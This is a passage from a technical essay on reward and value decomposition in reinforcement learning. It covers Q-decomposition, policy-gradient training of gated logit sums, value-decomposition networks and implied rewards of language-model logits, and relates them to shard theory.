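If the joint policy in the waiting example is to go Left, the part for A has the values (1, 0, 0.9) for Left, Right and Wait, and the part for B has (0, 1, 0). These are the successor features of the policy for A from the previous section. They sum to the correct values (1, 1, 0.9), whereas adding the separately optimal values gave 1.8 for Wait. The part for B accurately predicts 0 for Wait, because this agent goes Left after waiting. That value isn't optimal for B, since an agent that wanted only B could wait and then go Right.

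*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) states the identity as a theorem and notes that the component values don't include the weights. If a unit of B becomes worth 3, the same parts therefore give (1, 3, 0.9), and the greedy choice becomes Right.

But once the agent changes its policy, the parts' values are out of date. If the agent always goes Right, the part for A should value Wait at 0 instead of 0.9, although reward A has not changed. So a part's values depend on what the other parts lead the agent to do.

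The weights also have to be constant. If a gate varied with the state, the gate in the current state would multiply rewards the agent receives later, in states where the gate has a different value. The weighted sum would then generally not equal the value of the gated reward.

### Learning the values of the joint policy

Russell and Zimdars built an agent around this sum and called the method Q-decomposition. Each subagent has its own reward function and learning process, and reports a value for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. Reporting values works better than recommending actions. If the waiting example had a fourth action that yielded 0.8 of A and 0.8 of B, one subagent would recommend Left and the other Right, so a vote could never select the new action, although its total of 1.6 is the highest.

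What the subagents learn depends on the update rule. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and subagent $i$ receives $r_i$, the rule shifts $Q_i(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target. Two standard rules use these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

In the Q-learning target, each subagent uses the action best for its own reward. In the Sarsa target, $a'$ is the action the arbitrator chose next, so it is the same for every subagent. Adding up the Sarsa targets gives $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, which is the Sarsa target for a single learner on the total reward. The subagents together therefore learn what a single learner would, and Russell and Zimdars find that the resulting policy is globally optimal. Adding up the Q-learning targets instead maximizes each subagent's value separately before summing, while the correct target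 sums the values first and then picks the one action that maximizes the total.

Sarsa has a drawback if the agent explores by sometimes acting at random, because the subagents then learn the values of the exploring policy. Suppose the agent in the waiting example takes Left with probability 0.8 and each other action with probability 0.1. For Wait, the subagent for A learns a value of 0.79 and the subagent for B learns 0.10. These sum to 0.89, so the agent still prefers Left or Right, but if exploration stops, the correct values are 0.9 for A and 0 for B.

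Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, solve this with a rule adapted from multi-agent learning. The agent first finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, $a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a')$. It then moves each part's value estimate towards $r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a^{+})$, whether or not it actually takes $a^{+}$ next. The parts can therefore learn the values of the greedy policy from exploratory behaviour.

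In the waiting example, the new rule and separate Q-learning differ after three trials if all values start at zero and the learning rate is 1. Trying Left and Right once each gives both parts the correct values for those actions. The totals are then tied, so we take $a^{+}$ to be Left. When the agent tries Wait, the new rule assigns that action 0.9 in the part for A and 0 in the part for B. Separate Q-learning assigns it 0.9 in both parts, and the agent then waits forever.

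Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, every part converges to the value of its own reward under the optimal joint policy. The total follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, so existing proofs cover it. Convergence is harder to prove for individual parts, because each part's target depends on an action selected using all of them. The usual proofs need each update to be a contraction, a mapping that brings any two value functions closer together, and the updates of individual parts don't appear to have this property early in learning. They show that the updates do have it after finitely many steps, and that the correct values of the parts are the fixed point. When two policies are equally good, as in the waiting example, the total is still unique, but the division between A and B depends on which policy the agent follows.

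### What each part assumes about future actions

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, compare three assumptions that a part can make about later choices. They call the parts advisors and the arbitrator an aggregator. An advisor's values can assume that its own favourite action will come next, that the next action will be random, or that the aggregator will choose. Applied to the waiting example, the assumptions give these values for Wait:

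| Assumed later choices | Wait, part for A | Wait, part for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part's own best action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A random action | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| The aggregator's action, here Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Assuming that future actions are random gives a consistent total because all the parts use the same assumption. It also leads to the right choice here, but it is generally a poor basis for planning, since an agent that expects to act randomly will undervalue anything that takes several deliberate steps to reach.

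Laroche and colleagues explain what goes wrong under the first assumption with a problem structured like the waiting example. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and discount factor $\gamma$, waiting has a total of $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$, so the agent waits forever if this exceeds each reward. When the rewards are equal, this happens for any discount factor above 0.5. They call a state where the agent gets stuck this way an attractor.

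Attractors can't occur if no action is worse for any advisor than losing a turn. In the waiting example, Right is worse than losing a turn for the part for A, because it ends the episode before the agent can collect A. The condition usually fails in navigation too, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Suppose an agent in a maze has a wall to its south and is equally far from three fruits. With a discount of 0.9, the advisors' separately optimal values add up to 2.43 for walking into the wall and 2.36 for each of the other moves, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

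The experiment used Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The maze had 75 places where a fruit could appear, each with a probability of one half, and two ghosts that moved at random. Eating a fruit gave a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gave a reward of -10. Each fruit location and each ghost had its own advisor. The maximum expected score was 37.5, while two deep Q-networks, which each learned a single value function from an image of the maze, stopped improving near 20. Advisors that assumed their own best actions would be followed did very badly with a discount of 0.9, but had the best scores of all with a discount of 0.4. Advisors that assumed the aggregator would choose the actions came close to those scores with a discount of 0.9. They also coped better with random noise in the rewards, even when its variance was 100 times that of the noise faced by the advisors with the 0.4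 discount.

The Pac-Boy experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving each part its own reward, because the advisors also had a much simpler learning problem. A fruit advisor received only Pac-Boy's position, so it had 76 states to learn, while the full game has about $10^{28}$. If every advisor receives the full state and updates using the aggregator's best action, their updates add up to exactly Q-learning on the total reward. Restricting the input removes this guarantee, because a fruit advisor that doesn't receive the ghosts' positions can't predict when the aggregator will turn away from the fruit.

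### Using the parts to explain decisions

Correct component values also show why an agent prefers one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's component values from the other's and list the differences. In the waiting example, an agent whose policy is to go Left values Right 0.1 above Wait, because Right gains 1 of B and loses 0.9 of A. When there are many components, they find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, that set is B alone.

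Such explanations are misleading if the parts learned as though each would act alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in a grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure, where reaching treasure ends the episode. An agent with separate Q-learners stood directly below the treasure and kept moving into a wall, because its values for gold were calculated as if it could still collect the gold later, which taking the treasure would prevent. Agents whose parts learned the joint policy's values found the optimal route, and their component values were almost exactly right.

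MacGlashan and colleagues apply the decomposition to soft actor-critic, a method that trains a value network and a separate policy network with a bonus for randomness. Their version has one value output for each component reward and treats the randomness bonus as another component, so the identity still holds. They compared it with the original method on eight simulated control tasks. Both methods used the same total rewards and settings, so the test is cleaner than the one on Pac-Boy.

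Sharing a policy doesn't make the decomposition less accurate in principle, but the first version that MacGlashan and colleagues built performed clearly worse than the original soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. The first version did this separately for each component, which made the totals too low because a sum of minima can't be higher than the minimum of the sums. They fixed this by using all the component values from whichever network had the lower total. Sharing a network also made the decomposition harder to learn, because the gradients, the directions in which each component's error would change the network, sometimes conflicted. They therefore changed how they combined the gradients. With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the original overall, although its scores varied more.

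They also introduce a measure of how much each component influences a decision. For actions that are continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, the influence of component $i$ is

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\nabla_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,a)\right\rVert$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy selects, $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Because the values add up, this equals $\lambda\lvert w_i\rvert\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i^{\pi}\rVert$, the strength with which the component pushes the action in some direction. A component with a large value that is the same for every action has no influence, just as adding a constant to all logits changes nothing. Two components that push hard in opposite directions both have a lot of influence, even if the agent's action stays the same.

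In a simulated walking task with obstacles, the penalty for falling dominated early in training, and many agents learned to stand still. Gradually increasing the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 led to more forward progress early in training. For one trained walker, the reward for moving forward dominated most of the time, but the falling penalty dominated at the edge of a pit. So the components' influence on decisions can change with context even though their weights in the value sum are fixed. In shard theory, the influence of shards also changes with context.

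*Strategy Masking* (2025) changes an agent's behaviour after training by leaving some components of its decomposed values out of the decision. The identity guarantees that the remaining values are correct for the old policy, but not that the agent will do well with them. In the waiting example with the door, suppose the agent has learned to enter and go Left. If a user removes the component for A, the remaining component gives both Enter and Stay a value of 0, because the old policy would never have collected B. The agent may then stay outside, although it could enter, go Right and earn 0.9. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise mention that component values under one policy don't predict what the agent could achieve after retraining with new weights.

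### One module per need or a single network

Separate rewards may also help an agent explore. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a grid world with four resources and an agent with four internal needs, such as food and water. Each need had a target level of 5, started at 0.5 and fell slowly unless the agent stood where the matching resource was plentiful. A modular agent had one Q-learning network per need and chose the action with the highest sum of values. A second agent used a single deep Q-network with a combined reward. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and learned over 30,000 steps.

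The single network did better when it began with a longer period of random actions. The modular agent performed as well as the best single networks, or better, with only 1% random actions from the start. Dulberg and colleagues' explanation is that when one need determines where the agent goes, the modules for the other needs learn about places they wouldn't have led it to. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered before. The single network then lost control of the other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them stable.

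These results support separate modules, but they don't isolate the effect of separate rewards, because the single network's reward wasn't the sum of the modules' rewards. Each module's reward was the reduction in the squared distance from its target, while the single network's reward was the reduction in $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, where $d_i$ is the distance for need $i$. At the start, the squared distances add up to 81, but the combined measure is 40.5. The combined measure also gives relatively more weight to the need furthest from its target.

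The modules also learned by separate Q-learning, the rule that fails in the waiting example. One reason it worked may be the discount of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the single network best. Laroche and colleagues find that in mazes with four reversible moves and no negative rewards, an agent can't get stuck in an attractor if the discount is 0.5 or lower. That result doesn't strictly cover a world where falling levels can produce negative rewards, but it suggests that a modular agent with a higher discount might have done worse.

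A follow-up from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar benefits in a wider range of environments and finds that modular agents cope well as the number of needs grows. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the group's modules as independent learners that compete when the agent selects an action. They sound a lot like shards, except that each module's reward depends only on its own need.

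Parts can share a policy and still add up correctly, and experience from other parts can even help. The difficulty for shards must therefore come from having no reward of their own. Every update rule here needs a separate $r_i$ for each part, and an agent that receives 1 unit of reward without learning whether it came from A or B has no $r_i$ to use.

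## What does a single reward teach each part of a jointly trained policy?

Policy-gradient methods can train all the parts of a policy on one reward, without a record of which part produced it, because they change every parameter in the direction that raises the total reward. When the policy is a gated sum of logits, each part receives the same error signal, scaled by its own gate.

### The gradient for one part

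Write the logits as $z(s,a)=\sum_i g_i(s)\,z_i(s,a)$, and let $J$ be the discounted reward that the agent can expect from the start of an episode. Let $n(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy gradient theorem gives the effect of any parameter $\theta$ on $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s n(s)\sum_b\frac{\partial\pi(b\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

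Take $\theta$ to be the logit of one action $a$. Raising it slightly increases the probability of $a$ at the rate $\pi(a\mid s)(1-\pi(a\mid s))$ and lowers that of every other action $b$ at the rate $\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi(b\mid s)$. Putting these rates into the theorem leaves

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)}=n(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

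The quantity $A^{\pi}$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, state this formula as their first lemma. The gradient for a single part follows from the chain rule, since $z$ changes by $g_i(s)$ for each unit of change in $z_i$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i(s,a)}=g_i(s)\;n(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

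Only the gate has the index $i$. The other three factors apply to the whole agent, and the advantage depends on the total reward and the joint policy.

In the waiting example, suppose both goals are present, all logits are 0 and both gates are 1. The agent picks each action a third of the time, and its expected return is 0.952. Left and Right therefore have an advantage of 0.048, and Wait, worth 0.857, has an advantage of −0.095. The agent makes 1.43 discounted visits to the state, so the gradient is (0.023, 0.023, −0.045) for Left, Right and Wait. Both parts receive this same gradient, so a part that a designer intended for goal A learns to favour Right as strongly as Left.

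The formula assumes the part has a separate score for every state. If a part ignores what distinguishes several states, it gives the same scores in all of them, and its gradient is the sum over those states. In a neural network, the gradient is also multiplied by the effect of each weight on the part's scores. So parts can come to differ because of their gates, starting values and architecture, but not because of the reward.

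Gates can learn too, and their gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g_i(s)}=n(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\,z_i(s,a)$$

The average advantage under the policy is zero, so the sum is the covariance between the part's scores and the advantages. A gate grows in contexts where its part gives high scores to better-than-average actions. This update makes parts more specialized, but it uses the same advantage as the rest of the policy's training.

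### Shared error and blocking

Once some parts have solved a problem, the others have little left to learn from it. Suppose one part in the waiting example already has the scores (10, 10, 0), and a new part joins it with scores of 0 and a gate of 1. The agent now waits about once in 44,000 choices, and the new part's gradient for Left is about 20,000 times smaller than the 0.023 above. The new part learns little because it joined second, though it might have been just as good at the task.

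Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. In Leon Kamin's experiments in the 1960s, rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When Kamin then added a light to the noise before the same shock, the rats learned little about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a model that updates the predictions of all the cues present using one shared error, the difference between the actual outcome and the sum of those predictions. When the noise already predicts the shock, the error is close to zero, so the light's prediction barely changes. The policy gradient instead has a separate error for each action, and these errors vanish when the agent chooses well, whether or not any part of the policy predicts the reward.

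Unequal gates produce a milder version of this effect. If one part's gate is fixed at 1 and another's at 0.5, the second part's scores change half as fast as the first's, and its gate then halves the effect of those changes, so the first part contributes 80% of what the two learn together. The second part can catch up only in contexts where its gate is open and the first part's is not.

### How often the goals appear together

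The effect of joint training on a part therefore depends on which other parts are active at the same time. The calculation below illustrates this in the waiting example, but it is not a published finding.

Suppose each episode takes place in one of three contexts, with only A available, only B available, or both. If B is missing, Right still ends the episode but gives no reward, and the same is true of Left if A is missing. Part 1's gate is 1 when A is available and 0 otherwise, and part 2's gate depends on B in the same way. Neither part's scores depend on the context.

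The agent also needs a small bonus for randomness. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that without one, the optimal policy is deterministic, and a softmax reaches it only as its parameters go to infinity. Mei and colleagues prove that with the bonus and a table of logits, exact gradient ascent approaches the optimal soft performance exponentially fast if episodes can start in any state. The optimal policy's logits are the soft Q-function divided by the temperature, plus an arbitrary constant in each state. At a low temperature, multiplying the logits by the temperature gives values close to the ordinary optimal action values, apart from that constant, so the scores below are also multiplied by the temperature.

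**If A and B never appear together**, part 1 learns only in episodes where it alone controls the agent. It ends at (1, 0, 0.9) plus a constant, the optimum for reward A. Training never changes the average of a part's three scores, because the gradient's entries add up to zero, so a part that starts at zero ends at (0.37, −0.63, 0.27). The premise of separate optimality holds here despite the single reward, but it doesn't help if both goals later turn up together. The two parts then give Wait the highest total, and the agent waits. (If the context could change during an episode, part 1's advantage would also depend on what part 2 did later, and the two would no longer learn as if alone.)

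**If A and B always appear together**, training determines only the sum of the two parts, which is (1, 1, 0.9) plus a constant. Both parts receive the same gradient at every step, so if they start at zero, both end at (0.5, 0.5, 0.45), up to a constant, and neither ranks A above B. If they start out different, the difference stays. Adding any function of state and action to one part and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the reward. For example, the pair (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0) gives the same behaviour as (7, −3, 0) and (−6, 4, 0.9).

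**If A and B sometimes appear together**, part 1 has to produce good choices alone in some episodes and when its scores are added to part 2's in others. The scores (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4) work in both cases. Their sum is (1, 1, 0.8), so a correct action scores highest in all three contexts. With 1 and 0 for the other actions, any score for Wait below 0.5 works. The true value of waiting is 0.9 in every context, so these parts produce good choices even though their scores for Wait are wrong.

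Gradient ascent stops when the gradients from the different contexts cancel, even if none of them is zero, so it doesn't reach exactly those numbers. With a temperature of 0.1, three equally common contexts and parts that start at zero, it stops when part 1 has logits of about (4.3, 0, 2.3) plus a constant, whereas training on A alone would give (10, 0, 9.4). When both goals are present, the jointly trained agent waits 41% of the time and collects 0.93 of a possible 1. An agent that added the separately trained parts would collect 0.003. The jointly trained agent still gives Wait a slightly higher total than Left or Right, so it would wait forever if it always took the action with the highest total instead of sampling.

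For each action, every combination of gates that occurs in training puts one condition on the parts' scores.

| Contexts in training | Conditions on the two parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A only, B only | Two | Each part reaches its separate optimum |
| Both | One | Only the total is determined |
| A only, B only, both | Three | The parts compromise |
| A only, both | Two | Part 1 reaches its separate optimum, and part 2 learns a correction to it |

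In the last case, B is never available without A. Part 1 can settle at (1, 0, 0.9). The two parts should add up to (1, 1, 0.9), so part 2 becomes (0, 1, 0). This satisfies all the conditions, but part 2 is not optimal for B.

The premise that each part is separately optimal therefore fits better when the parts' contexts overlap less often. When overlap is rare, gradients from episodes without it outweigh gradients from episodes with it, so the parts stay close to their separate optima. In shard theory's example of the baby, a juice-shard that usually fires alone should be close to its separate optimum, while one that always fires together with a crying-shard could take almost any form.

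### Ensembles and motor skills

Researchers have seen the arbitrary split cause trouble in supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compare two ways to train several networks whose outputs are averaged. Either each network learns to be accurate by itself, or all of them learn from the error of the average. For a squared error with target $y$, outputs $f_j$, weights $w_j$ that add up to 1 and average $\bar f$,

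$$(\bar f-y)^2=\sum_j w_j(f_j-y)^2-\sum_j w_j(f_j-\bar f)^2$$

Two equally weighted networks that output 6 and −4 for a target of 1 have an average error of zero, although each has a squared error of 25. The last term, the disagreement between them, is also 25 and cancels their average squared error. Jeffares and colleagues find that jointly trained networks do shift their outputs in opposite directions, and that the cancellation carries over poorly to new data. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks reached 62.7% accuracy, against 68.1% for five trained separately. Separate training did better with all eight architectures they tried. The two methods correspond to the two bottom cells of the table in the first section, so the comparison changes only whether the parts learn alone. However, it involves no actions or delayed rewards, and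 misjudging an image is a different kind of error from misjudging the future.

The closest system with a single agent comes from animation and robotics. Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, build a policy by multiplying the action distributions of eight primitives, each raised to a power set by a gate:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{8}\pi_i(a\mid s)^{w_i(s,g)}$$

Here $g$ is the current goal. The logarithm of the product is a sum of log probabilities, each multiplied by its gate, which is the same form as the gated sum of logits. The primitives and gates learn together, as one policy, to make a simulated body imitate many recorded movements. Only the gates receive the goal as input. Peng and colleagues hide it from the primitives so that a single primitive can't become responsible for every goal, which they expect to encourage distinct skills.

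For new tasks, they freeze the primitives and train new gates. With this method, a simulated T-Rex learned to dribble a ball with a normalized score of 0.78, while none of the five alternatives with a reported result scored above 0.12. On an easier task, steering a two-legged character in a given direction, most methods did about equally well. For an ant moving in directions left out of the earlier training, learning from scratch was better. So jointly trained parts can be reused even though none of them was optimized for a reward of its own. But the new gates have to be trained, whereas value composition is meant to produce good behaviour without further training.

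### Value-decomposition networks

The most closely studied systems of this kind have several agents that share one reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, represent the value of a team's joint action as a sum with one term for each agent:

$$Q(h_1,\dots,h_n,a_1,\dots,a_n)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Agent $i$'s term depends only on its own observations so far, $h_i$, and its own action. Q-learning trains the sum on the team reward, and the error passes back through the addition to every term. As Sunehag and colleagues say, $\tilde Q_i$ need not be the action-value function of any particular reward, which distinguishes these networks from the decomposed-reward agents of the previous section. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest score in its own term, and together these choices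 maximize the sum.

They tested the method in two-player grid worlds. In one, called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when a player brought it back, and no signal showed which player had earned them. The learned terms still distinguished the players' contributions. Shortly before one player dropped off an object, its own term rose steeply while the other player's stayed almost flat. Across seven tasks, networks with summed terms clearly beat both a single network that controlled both players and two players that learned independently.

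A fully centralized learner often left one player inactive. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem and compare it to a football team whose weaker player learns not to shoot because the team scores fewer goals when that player does. As in blocking, one learner's success stops another from learning, but here it happens because the weaker player's exploration hurts the team, even though that player still has plenty to learn.

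The division in Fetch is neat largely because of what each term can depend on. In *Locality Matters*, Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2022) point out that a team reward can always be divided trivially, by giving all of it to one agent and nothing to the others. To look for a more useful division, they use the team reward to learn a separate reward for each agent that depends only on that agent's state and action. If every part receives the same state and scores the same action, as in a gated sum of logits, no such restriction rules out the trivial division.

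### What the summed terms converge to

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, work out what the individual terms learn. They study fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly computes a target $y(s,a)$, the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state, and then finds the sum of terms closest to it. Suppose that every agent observes the full state and that, in the data, the agents chose independently and tried every action. The best fit is then

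$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[y(s,a)\big]+w_i(s),\qquad\sum_i w_i(s)=0$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the other agents. The first expectation is the average outcome of agent $i$'s action, given what the others usually do. The second is the average outcome overall, which serves as a baseline. If every joint action pays the same, each agent's term gets an equal share of that payment. The functions $w_i$ are arbitrary as long as they add up to zero, so the split isn't unique, but the freedom is harmless. It shifts all of an agent's scores in a state by the same amount and can't change which one is highest.

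So a term measures how good an action is among particular teammates. It can change when they change, even if the reward doesn't. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, use a one-step game that makes this easy to check. One agent picks a row and the other a column, and both receive the number in that cell:

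| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **Row 1** | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | −30 | 1 |

If the column agent picks at random, the average payoffs of the three rows are −16.7, −18.3 and −19.7. Row 0 is best, and by symmetry so is column 0, so the agents settle on the payoff of 10. If the column agent instead picks column 1 with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the averages are −26, −2 and −26.9. Row 1 is now best, the same holds for column 1, and the agents keep getting 5. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, agents that already favor the same action can therefore keep choosing it even though another would give them a higher payoff.

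Their other results also depend on where the data come from. In a two-state example with uniformly random data and a discount above 0.8, the learned values grow without limit from any starting point. If the agents mostly follow their current policy and explore rarely, at least one stable set of values produces the optimal policy. The theorem doesn't rule out other stable sets that produce a worse policy, like the pair of habits above.

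### Stopping at a worse solution

Ye and colleagues prove that agents with separate policies can get stuck in this way when they learn by policy gradient from a common reward. Suppose both agents in the game above always choose 1. If each instead tries option 0 one time in a hundred, both choose 0 in only one of 10,000 rounds, for a reward of 10, but nearly 2% of rounds give −30. The average reward falls from 5 to 4.3. No small change to the two policies improves on 5, so learning stops there, as it does at the cell with a reward of 1. Their first theorem shows that in some tasks a region of starting points with positive volume leads to such an outcome.

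Their second theorem covers value-decomposition methods in which the agents' individual best actions always form the team's best action. It assumes methods flexible enough to represent any value function under that constraint, and shows that even these methods converge to a suboptimal policy in some tasks from some starting points. Plain sums are less flexible, and there may be no sum that fits the true values.

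QMIX, the best-known successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one of the terms increases. This keeps the individual and joint choices consistent while letting the weight of each term depend on the state (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but it doesn't remove the difficulty. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies both methods to four-component systems that need a minimum number of working components. Both found optimal policies when that minimum was three or four. When it was one or two, their policies were worse than optimal, because the value of maintaining one component then depends heavily on the state of the others.

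Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the monotonicity constraint in *Beyond Monotonicity*. They show that with uniformly random exploration, infinitely many sets of terms can fit the payoffs of a one-state game perfectly, including sets in which the agents' favourite actions don't form the best joint action. They also claim that when exploration is nearly greedy, gradient descent moves away from these inconsistent solutions. The proof can't be right as stated, because the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors and any solution that fits perfectly already minimizes it. Unconstrained QMIX did reliably find the best joint action in their matrix game experiments, but that result needs another explanation.

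These results apply to shards only in part, because each term in a value-decomposition network controls its own agent's action, whereas shards all influence the same action. As a result, parts of one policy that are active in the same state learn from the same error, whereas the agents in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) generally learn from different errors, because each agent's advantage for an action is an average over what the other agents might do.

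How much the total reveals about the parts also depends on whether they score separate actions or the same one. If each part scores its own action, knowing the sum for every joint action determines each part's scores up to a constant. If all the parts score the same action, the total doesn't constrain any one part's scores, and only contexts with different gates can separate them.

Parts that share an action don't get stuck in the way Ye and colleagues describe. A single policy over all nine cells of the game could move 1% of its probability from the 5 to the 10 and earn 5.05, with no risk of a −30. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent reaches the optimum for a single policy with a free logit for every state and action, if every state can be a starting state. That guarantee covers a gated sum if at least one part has a constant, nonzero gate and free scores in each state. The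 parts in the compromise case don't meet this condition because their scores must be the same in every context.

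## Can any learned influence be described as optimal for some reward?

Theorems about composing optimal parts only require each part to be optimal for some reward of its own, which need not be the environment's reward. For any bounded function of state and action, a short calculation gives a reward that makes the function optimal. In the waiting example, joint training can leave a part with the scores (1, 0, 0.4) for Left, Right and Wait. This part can therefore be optimal for some reward, even though waiting is really worth 0.9. This is the strongest argument that the theorems apply to jointly trained influences.

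### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The Bellman equation for optimal values normally takes a reward and gives values. Solving it for the reward instead gives

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $Q$ can be any bounded function. The subtracted term is the discounted value of the next state, which is zero if the action ends the episode. The result, $r_Q$, is the implied reward of $Q$.

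*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses this formula as a step in a longer argument and proves that $Q$ is the optimal action-value function for $r_Q$. First, $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward, because the equation adds back the term that the definition subtracted. Second, no other bounded function satisfies it. Suppose two did, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them. Each function equals the same reward plus $\gamma$ times its own best next value, so the two can't differ by more than $\gamma D$ anywhere. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $D$ must be zero.

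The best score of the compromise part (1, 0, 0.4) is 1, so its implied reward is 1 for Left, 0 for Right and $0.4-0.9\times 1=-0.5$ for Wait. An agent that received this reward would get 1 by going Left at once and $-0.5+0.9=0.4$ by waiting first, which are the part's scores. The part is therefore optimal for an agent that is rewarded for reaching A, gets nothing for reaching B and loses 0.5 every time it waits. The environment had no penalty for waiting. The penalty comes from the low score that joint training gave to Wait.

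With a bonus for randomness, the logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\frac{Q(s',a')}{\alpha}\right]$$

The same proof works because this function of the next state's values doesn't magnify differences either. Multiplying the logits by the temperature $\alpha$ gives the $Q$ used in the formula. At a temperature of 0.1, exact gradient ascent gave part 1 logits of about (4.3, 0, 2.3), so $Q$ is (0.43, 0, 0.23) and the implied reward is about 0.43 for Left, 0 for Right and −0.17 for Wait.

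*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses the soft formula to train a program to imitate an expert whose reward is unknown. Earlier methods guessed a reward, trained a policy on it and then revised the guess. IQ-Learn learns only a soft Q-function, which determines both the policy and the reward. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one, so a search over soft Q-functions can replace a search over rewards. In the experiments, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the environment's actual rewards. But the demonstrations came from experts at the task, so there was a real reward to recover, and the method also penalized some rewards, such as very large or uneven ones. A part of a jointly trained network doesn't come with such a reward or such a penalty.

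### Language-model logits as values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the construction to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Training with human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and usually has no discount. If $Q$ stands for the model's logits and $V(s')$ for the soft value of the longer text, the implied reward of a token is

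$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)-V(s')$$

where $\beta$ is the temperature. Without a discount the differences no longer shrink at each step, so the earlier proof fails. But every text ends, and one can work backwards from its last token, where there is no next value to subtract. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one here too, and conclude that every language model is optimal for some reward on tokens.

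They add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". One reason is that adding a positive constant to all the logits after a piece of text doesn't change the probabilities, but it raises the value of that text and so lowers the implied reward of the token that led to it. Two models with identical output probabilities can therefore have very different implied rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues use the result to explain direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred. The training adjusts the logits until the implied rewards of the preferred responses add up to more than those of the rejected ones. The implied reward therefore has to match judgments that people made independently of the model. A network without such training also has an implied reward, but that reward has to match only the network's own logits.

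### What the theorems say about implied rewards

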